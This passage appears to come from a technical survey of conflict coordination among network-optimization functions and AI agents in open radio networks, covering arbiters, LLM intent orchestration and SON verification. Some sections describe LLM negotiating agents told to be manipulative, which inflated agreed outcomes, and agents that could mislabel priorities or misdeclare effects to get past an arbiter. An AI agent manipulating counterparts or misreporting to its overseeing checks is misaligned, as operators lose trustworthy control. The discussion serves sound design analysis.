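Operators can also merge applications after they have learned separately. Cinemre and colleagues describe xApp distillation, in which one neural network learns to imitate several trained xApps. The result depends on how good the originals were, and operators may have to repeat the process when network conditions change.

Wadud and colleagues warn that merging optimizers into one application creates a black box that ties the operator to a single vendor, a dependence that open networks were meant to end. In 2011, Lobinger's team rejected merging even two functions because the result would be hard to extend. A merged optimizer also has a single point of failure, so a bad update can affect every setting at once instead of just one function, such as energy saving, and whatever that function disturbs.

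The two approaches can be combined. Load balancing and handover optimization act on the same threshold, so there is little benefit in keeping them separate when one company supplies both. A merged version could also find settings that neither would find alone. Energy saving can stay separate because it acts on different equipment at different times of day. A coordinator then has fewer conflicts to settle, and the operator can still replace one product without replacing the rest.

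### What decides the choice

The table compares what the four methods require. The entries are judgements based on how the methods work, because no study has tested all four on the same network.

| Method | Suitable time between changes | What a function must provide | Effect of adding functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Minutes or longer | Impact area and impact time | Longer waits |
| Fixed priority | Any, including less than a second | Only its command | Low-ranked functions seldom act |
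| Computed compromise | Long enough to collect predictions | Predicted utility at every setting | More predictions and more knock-on conflicts |
| Learned coordinator | Any, once trained | Only its command, if rewards come from measurements | Many more combinations to learn |

Some coordination methods are too slow for fast functions. An xApp may have to act within 10 milliseconds, so several rounds of questions to applications may take too long. Checking the xApp's command against a list of rules is fast enough. In *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, this took 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds on average, although with only five artificial applications. Moysen and Giupponi note that permission requests to a central management system travel over an interface that can't prioritize them over other traffic, so a coordinator for fast functions should sit in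 or near the base station.

Even with fixed priority, the simplest method, adding functions can leave less time for the lowest-ranked one. Suppose ten functions share a setting, and each of the nine higher-ranked ones holds it 10% of the time, independently of the others. The lowest-ranked function then finds the setting free only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). An operator could rotate the ranking or limit how long a function may hold a setting, but either change brings back some of the swings that fixed priority is meant to prevent.

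Locks also depend on trust, though less obviously than bargaining does. A function that overstates its impact area or impact time keeps competitors out of a larger area, or for longer, than necessary. The operator can check these claims more easily than a reported utility, because it can measure how far and how long a change affects the network. Fixed priority leaves the least room for false reports, which is a good reason to use it between competing vendors, even where a compromise would perform better in theory.

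Which of these options an operator can use depends on who owns the functions. A company that owns all of them can retrain them together, merge them or install the coordination matrix described earlier. An operator that buys finished xApps can't do this because, according to Cinemre and colleagues, developers have to train and validate xApps before publishing them, and nobody can modify them afterwards. The operator can only choose which xApps run and which of their commands reach the network. It could sensibly start with fixed priority for fast functions and locks for slow changes with wide effects, such as antenna tilt. A computed compromise becomes worth adding for a parameter once the operator can predict its effects without relying on the vendors.

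## Arbitrating AI agents whose decision rules are unknown

Most of the coordination methods covered so far depend on knowledge of the functions, such as their utilities, cross-effects or profiles. This knowledge is harder to get for AI agents and, if the agents keep learning, goes out of date sooner. An agent with a memory may respond differently to the same readings depending on what happened earlier, so recreating the test conditions may not reproduce the behaviour. If another company built the agent, the operator can't inspect its internal workings to find out why.

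Natanzi and Tang overstate the difference between AI agents and xApps when they describe xApps' logic as fixed, because some xApps already learn their policies, including the two that Cinemre and colleagues scheduled. Wadud and colleagues place the shift from fixed to learned logic earlier, with the learning functions that preceded open networks. They warn that independent learners with competing goals can reach unstable equilibria that static priority rules can't resolve.

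An agent acts on the network by changing the value of a known setting, whatever its decision rules are. An operator who controls how changes reach that setting can check the new value without understanding how the agent chose it.

### An arbiter that checks only declared effects

In Natanzi and Tang's system, AURA, an agent may not write to the network directly. It submits a proposal that contains its name, the change it would make to the shared settings, a priority class and an expiry time. An arbiter then decides whether the change goes through, judging only its declared effect and not the reasoning behind it.

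In the test, the shared settings belonged to one cell with 51 resource blocks and two slices. The protected slice carried traffic that must arrive within 18 milliseconds, and the throughput slice needed at least 8 Mbit/s. Each slice had a quota, the most blocks it could use at once, and a cap limited the total. If the quotas added up to more than the cap, the base station scaled both down in proportion. The arbiter made three checks:

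1. Feasibility: the quotas may not add up to more than the cap, the cap may not exceed 51, and the protected slice's quota may not fall below a floor.
2. Dwell time: at least 8 seconds must have passed since the last change to the same setting.
3. Minimum change: the change must be at least one block.

When proposals that arrive together conflict, the arbiter first considers those that restore a broken service guarantee, then those that raise throughput, then those that save energy. If a proposal fails a check, its agent learns which one and can try again with newer data.

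The method's parts are familiar. The dwell time serves the same purpose as the impact time in Bandh's locks, and the ranking is fixed priority. Natanzi and Tang say that the mathematics isn't new. The method is attractive because the operator needs no utilities, profiles or source code from the vendors.

### Why a 7-second delay calls for an 8-second wait

The dwell time is based on the loop delay, the time between an agent's action and its effect appearing in the data the agent reads. The agents acted every 5 seconds. Sampling and observation added an estimated 1 second, and applying a new setting took a median of 0.265 seconds over 750 measurements. The total is about 6.3 seconds, which the paper rounds up to about 7.

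An agent that acts every 5 seconds on data this old will repeat its changes. If it adds two blocks at time 0, the data at 5 seconds don't yet fully show the effect, so it adds two more. By the paper's formula, the overshoot is the step size times the number of decisions within the delay (rounded up), which here is 2 × 2 = 4 blocks. With a dwell time of 8 seconds, the arbiter refuses the change at 5 seconds. The agent can next act at 10 seconds, when its data cover a period after the first change took effect.

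The paper calls enforcement the bottleneck in this delay, but by its figures enforcement takes about a quarter of a second, while the interval between decisions is 5 seconds. A faster connection to the base station would therefore hardly shorten the dwell time. If an agent needed 12 seconds between decisions, the same calculation would give a dwell time of more than 13 seconds.

### Twenty runs on a simulated radio

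The latency agent proposed two more blocks for the protected slice whenever its delay exceeded 18 milliseconds, and two more for the throughput slice whenever that slice fell below 8 Mbit/s. When both were comfortably within their limits, it moved the quotas back toward their normal values. The energy agent lowered the cap by two blocks when the cell used less than 72% of it and raised it by two when use exceeded 92%. The expected conflict is a loop. A larger quota leaves blocks unused, so the energy agent lowers the cap. The base station then scales the quotas down, delay rises, and the latency agent proposes an even larger quota.

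The test ran real 5G software for a base station and two phones on one server, with a simulated radio link between them. Natanzi and Tang first had to repair the slice-control interface in the open-source base station software, which returned random readings and acknowledged commands without carrying them out. After they added the missing enforcement, raising one phone's quota from 13 to 38 blocks increased its throughput from 17.0 to 43.1 Mbit/s. This check is useful in itself, because other researchers who trusted the acknowledgements would have been testing commands that had no effect.

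Each run lasted 360 seconds. Both phones received 15 Mbit/s for the first minute. The load on the protected slice then rose to 22 Mbit/s for 90 seconds and fell back to 15 for 60 seconds. This cycle ran twice. The quotas started at 22 blocks for the protected slice and 18 for the throughput slice, under a cap of 48. Each of the four regimes had five runs. The next table gives the average movement of the settings, in blocks.

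| Regime | Protected quota, whole run | Protected quota, after 40 s | Cap, whole run | Cap, after 40 s | Cap, second load cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latency agent alone | 26.0 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 11.8 | 10.4 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Both agents, with arbiter | 4.4 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A second table gives the percentage of measurement periods in which each slice missed its target.

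| Regime | Protected slice, whole run | Protected slice, high load | Throughput slice, whole run | Throughput slice, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no agents | 82.8 | 82.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Latency agent alone | 81.7 | 80.6 | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 84.5 | 85.6 | 40.2 | 46.7 |
| Both agents, with arbiter | 92.9 | 92.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the paper's main results, the cap's movement after the first 40 seconds fell from 8.4 blocks to 0.4 with the arbiter, and the throughput slice almost always met its target.

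### How much of the harm came from interaction

Natanzi and Tang's central claim is that the two agents cause instability together that neither causes alone. Their evidence is that the cap moved when both agents ran and stayed still when only the latency agent ran. But the latency agent can't change the cap, so the second result was certain in advance. The informative test would have been to run the energy agent alone. Its rule responds to utilization, which the traffic script changes four times in each run, so it might have moved the cap just as far without the latency agent. The paper states that the cap doesn't move when either agent runs alone, but it reports no run of the energy agent by itself.

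The harm to the throughput slice isn't an interaction effect either, since the latency agent alone caused violations 55.0% of the time and adding the energy agent lowered that to 40.2%. The cause of the violations under the latency agent alone is unknown, and the quotas don't readily explain them. If the protected quota climbed by 26 blocks to 48, as the table suggests, the scaling rule would leave the throughput slice 48 × 18/66, or about 13 blocks. In an earlier check with two phones, 13 blocks carried 19.1 Mbit/s, more than twice the required 8 Mbit/s. The processors were only about 10% busy in these runs, so the violations probably didn't come from a shortage of computing power, which had sometimes made the simulator starve one of two phones.

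There is also little sign of a lasting oscillation. The paper's theory predicts a cycle of at least 4 blocks, but in the second load cycle the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs. Only one run reached the predicted size, and a movement of 2 blocks is a single step. The cap moved mostly early on, which looks more like a slide toward a limit. The stability theory from the earlier section would predict this, because a larger quota pushes the cap down and a lower cap pushes the quota up. The cross-effects therefore have the same sign, as in the escalating pair. According to the proof sketch, settings that are confined to a range and can't rest at the joint target have to cycle, but they could also come to rest at the edge of the range.

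A simpler fault probably contributed. The latency agent kept requesting more blocks in response to a delay measurement that it could barely influence. The protected slice missed its target more than 80% of the time in every regime, because delay on the simulated radio was noisy and often above 18 milliseconds whatever the agents did. Judging by the throughput tests, 22 blocks could carry roughly 25 to 29 Mbit/s and the peak load was 22 Mbit/s, so extra blocks could do little to reduce delay. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, a survey of data in open networks, argue that the reliability of such agents depends strongly on whether their data are trustworthy and timely. An arbiter that checks only the proposed change can't detect that an agent is reacting to a measurement it barely influences.

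### What the arbiter changed

The arbiter rejected 548 proposals over its five runs, 537 for failing the feasibility check and 11 because of the dwell time. The minimum-change check rejected none, because both agents always moved by two blocks and the threshold was one.

A short sequence of steps could explain these numbers. The quotas initially add up to 40 under a cap of 48, which leaves eight spare blocks. Suppose the latency agent raises one quota to 26 in two steps, while the energy agent lowers the cap to 44 in two steps. The other quota is 18, so the total now equals the cap. The agents keep proposing larger quotas and lower caps, and the arbiter keeps refusing because any such change would break the feasibility rule. The paper reports that the system settled at these same values, with quotas of 26 and 18 and a cap of 44.

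Priority can't break this deadlock, because a proposal to restore the protected slice ranks highest but still fails the feasibility check while the cap is unchanged. Natanzi and Tang suggest composite proposals, which would let an agent request a larger quota and a higher cap in one step. This seems a good idea, though it would also let the latency agent undo the energy agent's work whenever the latency agent reports a violation.

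The feasibility rule probably accounted for nearly all of the benefit. It stopped the latency agent from taking capacity from the other slice, a harm the agent could cause on its own. It also removed the interaction between the agents, because the cap affects service only when the quotas exceed it. The convergence argument depends on the dwell time, which caused only 2% of refusals. No run removed one check at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the dwell time was needed.

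The arbitrated agents achieved little compared with leaving the settings alone. Violations in the throughput slice were 0.3% with the arbiter and 0.6% with fixed settings, a difference that could easily be chance. The protected slice did worst under arbitration, with 92.9% violations against 82.8% for fixed settings, even though it had more blocks. To find out why, Natanzi and Tang ran the network without agents, with the settings fixed at 26, 18 and 44, and the slice's violations were 87.0%. They attribute the remaining six points to side effects of live operation, such as repeatedly rewriting the settings, but leave the question open. The arbitrated network ended with a cap four blocks lower, but the paper doesn't measure energy.

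An operator who has to run both agents is still much better off with the arbiter, as the throughput slice shows. But an operator who hasn't yet installed the agents should first compare the network's performance with and without them.

### A guarantee that depends on the agents

Natanzi and Tang argue that under arbitration the changes must eventually stop at a feasible state, however an agent makes its decisions. Their proof sketch assumes that each admitted change improves the most important unmet objective, but the arbiter doesn't check this. An agent could propose raising a quota by two blocks, then lowering it by two blocks 10 seconds later, and keep alternating. If there is room under the cap, every proposal would be feasible, respect the dwell time and exceed the minimum change, so the arbiter would admit them all and the changes would never stop.

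A learning agent might well do something similar while it tries out actions. The two rule-based test agents couldn't do this, so the guarantee still needs a test with agents whose behaviour is unknown. Natanzi and Tang plan such a test with a learned policy or a language model on a real radio link.

A weaker guarantee holds for any agent that can reach the network only through the arbiter. The settings always stay within the feasible range, and a dwell time of 8 seconds means each setting can change at most once every 8 seconds, or about 45 times in a 360-second run. This limits how fast an agent can do damage and how extreme the settings can become, but not how bad a feasible setting may be for users.

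The arbiter also relies on what agents declare. Each proposal includes its own priority class, so a vendor could label every request as urgent unless the operator assigns the classes. It would be harder for an agent to keep misdescribing the change itself if the arbiter applies that change, as it did in the test. Natanzi and Tang suggest checking afterwards whether the observed effects match the declared ones, and isolating agents whose behaviour diverges.

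### Language models that choose the applications

Several research groups use language models one level higher, to decide which applications should run. The starting point is an intent, a goal that states the desired result but not the method, such as keeping delay below 400 milliseconds for augmented-reality users. *Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) tested this approach with GPT-5, 14 xApps and seven intents. Before the system writes a policy, one agent sorts the potential conflicts by whether they involve equipment, parameters, vendors or intents.

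In *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a larger system with two language-model agents. A Reasoning Agent decides which new intents to admit and which xApps should serve them. Ordinary software deploys the choice and measures the results for 120 seconds. If the results miss any target, a Diagnosis Agent names the suspect xApps and the type of conflict, and the Reasoning Agent tries again, up to ten attempts in all.

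The diagnosis adds two types of conflict to the three familiar ones. In a policy conflict, two intents share one running copy of an xApp that can't serve both. In an objective incompatibility, no choice of xApps can meet all the targets. Identifying an objective incompatibility is useful because no coordinator can resolve it, so someone has to give up a target.

The simulated network had 300 users and a catalogue of 17 xApps. In ten test cases, new intents arrived while others were already in service. Li and colleagues compared their system with three adapted methods: the PACIFISTA severity score at two tolerances, an optimizer called OREO that selects and shares xApps, and a causal graph that estimates each xApp's effects. The language-model results are averages of five runs, and the others come from one run.

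| Method | Cases with all targets met, out of 10 | New intents admitted | Attempts per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, full system | 9.0 | 15.4 | 2.16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, no diagnosis | 8.4 | 14.2 | 3.28 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, no step-by-step prompts | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.90 |
| Qwen 72B, full system | 7.8 | 12.8 | 3.88 |
| Qwen 72B, no diagnosis | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.76 |
| Causal graph | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| PACIFISTA, tolerance 0.25 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
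| PACIFISTA, tolerance 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OREO | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The paper reports that its system admitted over 15 times as many new intents as the earlier methods. The ratio is accurate, but the best earlier method admitted only one intent, and the earlier methods had one attempt while the language models had up to ten. The ten cases contain 29 new intents, 23 of which can be met individually. Nobody calculated how many can be met together, so it is unclear how close the system's 15.4 admitted intents are to the best possible result.

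Diagnosis made a large difference for the weaker model and a small one for the stronger, where the gap between 9.0 and 8.4 is within the variation between runs. Learning from failure in a live network would also disrupt service, because every failed attempt would mean at least two minutes in which some users don't get the service they were promised, including users whose service was fine before the new intent arrived.

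Li and colleagues also ran the system on a real cell with two 5G modules, and one of the five live cases bears directly on arbiters like AURA's. An xApp was already holding a module's download speed near 2 Mbit/s by adjusting its share of resource blocks every 3 seconds. A new intent required a limit of 4 on the module's modulation and coding scheme, an index of how densely the base station packs data into the signal. The xApp chosen for this declared no settings or indicators in common with the first. After it was deployed, the index stayed at 9, above the required limit.

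The Diagnosis Agent attributed the failure to a control object that both xApps wrote to. Each periodic update by the speed limiter erased the other xApp's limit, which had worked when tested separately. A second xApp failed in the same way, and the system then rejected the intent.

An arbiter that compares declared changes would have admitted both xApps, because neither declared a change to the other's setting. This is a real implicit conflict, and it came from a software interface, not from radio physics. The diagnosis was useful, but the agent could only pick another xApp or refuse the request. An engineer might have changed the update to preserve the other field, and then both intents could probably have been met.

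### Keeping the language model out of the fast loop

*Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (2026) lists one language-model system that needs 11.8 seconds to process an intent and another whose agents take 1 to 12 seconds per exchange. Both are too slow for an xApp, so designers tend to use the model to set goals occasionally and leave the repeated decisions to ordinary software.

*ORION* (Machado, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) follows this division strictly. A language model reads a request, such as one for a slice to serve 3,000 air-quality sensors, and fills in a standard booking form. It has to leave blank whatever the request doesn't mention. Software checks the form for missing fields and impossible values. The model then classifies the slice type, and fixed code does the rest, including calculating the slice's share of resource blocks. This share is the requested throughput divided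 by the cell's maximum, as a percentage rounded up. In tests with GPT-5, the language-model stages accounted for most of the total delay, while the final control steps took from milliseconds to less than a second.

The team gave the same 100 requests to eight models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produced a policy for all of them, GPT-5 Nano for 97, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 17, and two open-weight Qwen models for 8 and 3. The models have since been superseded, so the way the weak ones failed matters more than the scores. Most often, they wrote a plausible answer but never called the booking tool. A language model acting as judge gave the Qwen model that produced 3 policies an average of 0.79 out of 1 for these answers, higher than GPT-5's 0.75, so an operator who relied on the judge would have preferred that model to GPT-5.

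ORION does little about conflicts between requests. The simulated base station refuses an allocation if the total would exceed the cell's capacity, which is the same kind of check as AURA's feasibility rule. The design includes monitoring and rollback, but the prototype doesn't implement automatic adaptation.

An auction can handle the repeated conflicts. In *Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing Using Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model gives each slice a priority weight when the operator's intent changes. The weight determines the slice's budget, its income and how aggressively it bids. The slices' agents, which use no language model, then bid for resources in repeated auctions modelled on the Vickrey auction. In a standard Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder gains nothing by misstating what the item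 is worth to it. This would address the false utilities discussed earlier, but it isn't guaranteed to hold when the same bidders meet repeatedly with limited budgets.

### Agents that negotiate in words

In some designs, the agents settle the conflict themselves. *Maestro* (Chatzistefanidis, Leone and Nikaein, 2024) had language-model agents negotiate on behalf of companies that share a base station. In the first experiment, one GPT-4o agent tried to minimize the station's throughput to save money, and another tried to maximize it for quality. A fair compromise was about 50 Mbit/s. Each agent's instructions gave it a personality, and every pairing played 50 games of up to five rounds.

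| Cost agent | Quality agent | Average outcome (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 55 |
| Agreeable | Disagreeable | 64 |
| Vulnerable | Disagreeable | 72 |
| Normal | Toxic | 83 |
| Vulnerable | Toxic | 100 |
| Disagreeable | Toxic | 51 |

Two normal agents agreed on 55 Mbit/s in about 7 seconds. When the quality agent was instructed to be toxic, meaning highly disagreeable and manipulative, the average agreed rate rose to 83 Mbit/s, although the network and both companies' needs were the same. Negotiations with a stubborn cost agent took 20 to 40 seconds and sometimes ended without agreement. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues consider these times acceptable for service agreements but a challenge for real-time control.

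This is a verbal version of misreporting a utility, and it is easier because a vendor only has to tell its agent to be unpleasant and doesn't need to know the coordinator's formula. The full design includes a unit that looks for malicious arguments and can issue warnings or penalties, but the paper doesn't measure how well it works. AURA's arbiter has an advantage here because it doesn't process arguments.

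In a second experiment, an optimizer calculated a target consensus and passed it to the mediating agent. Without this help, negotiated values missed the target by 8 Mbit/s on average. The agents came closer when they received the target as advice, and matched it when they had to follow it. The match is true almost by definition, since the error was measured against the optimizer's own target. An operator who only needs the number could use the optimizer's answer and skip the negotiation.

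The paper also reports that groups of 2, 5 and 10 agents all converged in about four rounds, and concludes that the time to agree doesn't grow with the number of agents. But the experiment stopped every negotiation after four rounds, so the similar times may only reflect that limit.

Other designs differ mainly in their procedure. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025) has agents for two slices negotiate bandwidth and computing power over several rounds, because a single offer would favor whichever agent moves first. In *Agoran* (2025), three tenants' agents accepted one of a mediator's offers within a single round in all four test phases, and the agreed terms met every slice's constraints. Quick agreement is plausible when an acceptable offer exists. It is harder under the objective incompatibility that Li and colleagues describe, where every possible offer misses at least one agent's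 target.

### What operators were doing in 2026

Operators have been more cautious than these designs. Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that Deutsche Telekom aims to move from separate automation projects toward increasingly autonomous networks, while keeping human approval for critical changes.

Human approval suits changes that are rare, slow and far-reaching, such as switching off a group of cells. It can't keep up with the proposals an arbiter handles, because two agents that each make a proposal every 5 seconds produce 24 a minute for a single cell. The operator therefore has to define which changes are critical, and the experiments suggest that the size of a single change is a poor guide. In AURA's test, a series of two-block steps was enough to starve a slice. A person reviewing the steps one at a time would probably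 have approved each of them, because the delay was above its limit. A threshold on the total change over several minutes would be more likely to catch such a series.

The industry is also working on conflicts between intents. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, runs joint demonstration projects called catalysts. One of them, "Conflict Management in Intent-Based Networks Phase Two", responds to clashes over resources between software agents as networks approach Level 4, one step below full autonomy on TM Forum's scale. Chris Thornton of Red Hat and Jörg Niemöller of Ericsson discuss the project at the association's 2026 event in Copenhagen (Le Maistre, 2026, *Red Hat and Ericsson tackle conflict in multivendor autonomous networks*).

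Standards already cover parts of this task. According to Machado and colleagues, TM Forum specifies a format for exchanging intents between systems, and 3GPP's version includes feasibility checks and priorities. An ETSI specification sets out how systems should detect, report and judge conflicts between intents. Machado and colleagues also find that these documents do not provide a complete reference implementation for open networks. A common format for intents would still help with the compatibility test described earlier, because the operator who assigned an agent its goal can use the format to record the target and tolerance that the test needs.

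## Checking results, finding the cause and undoing changes

A coordinator decides before a change takes effect, so it relies on a rule or a prediction. Only later measurements show whether the change helped. The self-check in 3GPP's cycle isn't reliable when several functions act in the same period. In the mid-2010s, researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Nokia developed a separate step called SON verification. It monitors the network after configuration changes and reverses those that seem to have caused harm.

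### Comparing cells with their normal behaviour

Tsvetkov, Ali-Tolppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Steiner Tree-Based Verification Approach for Handling Topology Changes in Self-Organizing Networks*, describe the procedure in three steps:

1. The verifier draws a verification area around each changed cell, for example the cell and its direct neighbours.
2. It compares the performance of these cells with a profile, a record of how each cell normally behaves.
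3. If a cell in the area performs abnormally, the verifier plans an undo action, which restores the changed cell's earlier stable configuration.

The comparison uses a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the current value is above or below the average. Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa (2016), in *An Adaptive Observation Window for Verifying Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks*, give the example of a cell whose handover success rate was 99.1 to 99.9% in six training samples and then fell to 90.2%. They calculate a z-score of −2.26, which is mild for such a large drop because they include the new value in the average and standard deviation. With six training samples, such a score can't fall below −2.27, so a success rate of 50% would score almost the same as 90.2%. Calculating the average and standard deviation from the training samples alone would give a score of about −31.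 More training data reduces the problem. With 70 samples, one for each training round in the paper's simulation, the limit is about −8.3.

The verifier also needs a suitable monitoring period. A coverage optimizer may try several antenna tilts before it finds a good one, and performance can dip during the search. A verifier that reacts to every dip will keep interrupting the search. If it waits too long, more changes accumulate and it becomes harder to tell which one lowered performance.

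Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa's solution is to react faster to bigger drops. They average a cell's z-scores for several indicators into one value *χ*, with signs chosen so that negative means worse, and use it to update a running state *τ*:

new *τ* = *αχ* + (1 − *α*) × old *τ*

The weight *α* is 0.2 when *χ* is within one standard deviation of normal, 0.4 between one and two, and 0.8 beyond that. The verifier intervenes when the average state of the area falls below −1.75. If the state starts at zero, one reading of −2.5 lowers it to −2, while a reading of −1.5 lowers it only to −0.6. In simulations, this method worked better than verification without the running state.

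The threshold still misses two kinds of problems. If every cell in an area stays 1.5 standard deviations below normal, the average approaches −1.5 and never triggers the verifier. Averaging can also hide a single failing cell. With six normal neighbours, its state would have to fall below −12.25 to trigger the verifier, which is impossible if no score can be lower than −8.3.

### When two reversals collide

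Undo actions can conflict with each other. In an example by Tsvetkov and colleagues, functions have reconfigured cells 2, 4 and 7, and cells 3 and 8 are performing badly. Cell 3 lies in the verification areas of both cell 2 and cell 4, so either change could be the cause, and undoing both might reverse a harmless one. The verifier therefore undoes one of them first, together with the change to cell 7, which doesn't conflict with either. It then waits for new measurements. If cell 3 recovers, the other change can stay.

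Tsvetkov, Sanneck and Carle (2015), in *A graph coloring approach for scheduling undo actions in self-organizing networks*, point out that an ordinary coordinator lacks the knowledge to resolve such a collision and may block the undo actions. Their method treats each undo action as a point and joins any two that collide. It then gives joined points different colours, using as few colours as possible. All actions of one colour can run together, and the largest colour group runs first. This repairs many cells quickly, but the size of a group does not indicate how likely its changes are to be the cause.

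Sometimes there isn't enough time to test colliding reversals separately. In an example by Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa, functions have changed cells 1, 3 and 5, cells 2 and 4 are performing badly, and all three verification areas include cell 4. Testing each reversal alone takes three time slots. If the operator allows only two, the verifier must undo two changes together, and should choose the pair least likely to include a harmless change. *Verification of Configuration Management Changes in Self-Organizing Networks* (2016) uses constraint optimization to choose, after a clustering step that removes false collisions.

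In data from a real 4G network, the verifier's plan for 28 November 2013 put 166 undo actions in the first slot and 2 in the second. The plan for 4 December put all 52 in the first slot. Undoing 166 changes at once reveals little about which of them were harmful, but with 15-minute slots, undoing all 168 one at a time would take 42 hours. Tsvetkov and colleagues report from earlier work that using more slots than necessary harms the network by delaying the reversals it needs.

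### Problems that an undo action can't fix

A verifier can also attribute damage to a configuration change that didn't cause it. When an energy-saving function switches a cell on or off, the handover figures of neighbouring cells may depart from their profiles, which describe the old set of neighbours. In the example with cells 2, 4 and 7, the network has also switched off cell 6, which may have caused the trouble in cells 3 and 8. Crowds can cause the same error. Traffic in one cell near a stadium departed from its profile mainly because of events there. Reversing a recent tilt change doesn't remove a crowd's extra traffic, but an additional cell can carry some of it if the network switches one on.

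Tsvetkov and colleagues therefore use a separate method, based on a Steiner tree, for cells that can be switched off. A Steiner tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins all required points, and it may pass through optional points if that lowers the total. Cells that are always on are required, and so are switchable cells with a high load. The other switchable cells are optional. Links have a higher weight where load is unusually high. The mobile network may switch on the optional cells that the tree uses, and it switches off the other optional cells.

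They tested this in a simulation with 32 large cells and 9 small ones. A coverage optimizer adjusted the tilt of 16 large cells while groups of users came and went. With the Steiner tree method, all 16 cells stayed closer to normal than with ordinary verification, which reversed some harmless tilt changes. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding those reversals, because the Steiner tree method also decided which small cells to switch on. In his dissertation, *Verification of Autonomic Actions in Mobile Communication Networks* (2017), Tsvetkov counts switching cells on or off as a corrective action, alongside restoring a configuration.

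The optimizing function may itself be causing the problem. Frenzel's *Objective-Driven Operations of Self-Organizing Networks* (2016) extends self-healing, the automatic repair of network faults, to failures in the SON system. His procedure detects a degradation, diagnoses its root cause, then chooses and carries out a recovery action.

A function can work correctly and still fail to reach its target. For example, a coverage optimizer can't close the hole left by a broken base station if the neighbouring antennas are already at the limit of their tilt. Undoing its last step wouldn't help, and further steps would only disturb other functions. Frenzel's system compares recovery actions using a technical model and a formal statement of the operator's objectives. The best response to a fault can therefore depend on whether the operator mainly wants coverage or capacity.

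### Deciding which loop caused a change

To find a cause, the operator needs a record of who did what and when. According to *Context Graph* (2026), open networks store this information in separate places. Radio measurements show how an indicator changed, but not which agent acted or which policy was active. An xApp's records show its action, but usually not what triggered it or what followed. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) proposes a single log entry for each decision, with the agent's identity, the proposed action and its criticality, the validators' responses, how any conflict was resolved, and the outcome with reasons. This entry describes the decision well, but somebody still has to connect it to later measurements.

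Even with a good log, traffic may have changed at the same time as the settings. Cells without the change can serve as a comparison. Suppose link failures rise from 2.0% to 3.5% in a changed cell, and from 2.1% to 3.0% in similar unchanged cells. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second rise from the first:

(3.5 − 2.0) − (3.0 − 2.1) = 0.6 percentage points

A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the full 1.5 points to the change. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the change, and that the change doesn't affect the comparison cells. Direct neighbours are a poor choice for comparison, even though their traffic is often similar, because a handover change affects them too.

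According to Wadud and colleagues, Riggio (2026) combines this method with two others to trace changes in indicators to rApps. Change detection finds when an indicator's behaviour shifted. Conditional Granger causality tests whether an rApp's past actions help predict the indicator after accounting for the indicator's own past and other influences. The combined method ranks the possible causes and reports shared responsibility if the evidence can't separate them.

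In some cases, no method can separate the causes from the available data. Suppose an indicator *y* depends on the actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ of two loops:

*y* = *β*₁*a*₁ + *β*₂*a*₂ + noise

If the loops always act at the same time and by the same amount, the operator can estimate only the sum *β*₁ + *β*₂ from the data. Reporting shared responsibility is then better than guessing, and the operator can learn more by letting one loop act alone for a while.

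Two loops can also share responsibility even when the evidence is perfect. Phones bounce between cells when *O* + *O′* > 2*H*. Suppose both offsets are 2 dB and the hysteresis is 3 dB. Load balancing raises *O* to 3.5 dB, and handover optimization lowers *H* to 2.5 dB. Neither change alone would meet the condition, but together they do, because the offsets now add up to 5.5 dB and 2*H* is 5 dB.

| Changes made | *O* + *O′* | 2*H* | Can phones bounce? |
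|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | No |
| Load balancing only | 5.5 | 6 | No |
| Handover optimization only | 4 | 5 | No |
| Both | 5.5 | 5 | Yes |

Neither change would have caused the problem alone, and undoing either one solves it. The operator should keep whichever change is more valuable, and a ranking of causes doesn't help with that choice.

Wadud and colleagues describe another approach, which uses logged data to estimate what would have happened if the network had used a different application. Nobody has shown that this method can restore a network in which several applications act at once.

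### What clean attribution costs

The surest way to tell which loop caused an effect is to let only one loop act at a time. If ten loops each need a 15-minute observation window, a full round takes 150 minutes. Loops that don't affect one another can share a window, so if the dependency map shows that the ten loops fit into three such groups, a round takes 45 minutes. The table assumes groups of four, three and three.

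| Arrangement | Minutes per round | Turns per loop per day | Pairs of loops that share a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loop at a time | 150 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Three groups | 45 | 32 | 12 |
| All together | 15 | 96 | 45 |

Finding the groups is another graph-colouring problem, with one window for each colour. Load balancing, handover optimization, coverage optimization and energy saving all affect one another, so in a single cell each needs its own window and grouping them saves no time. Large groups are realistic mainly for loops in cells that are far apart. The operator can't give a separate window to each action of a load balancer that acts every second, so it has to judge a series of those actions together.

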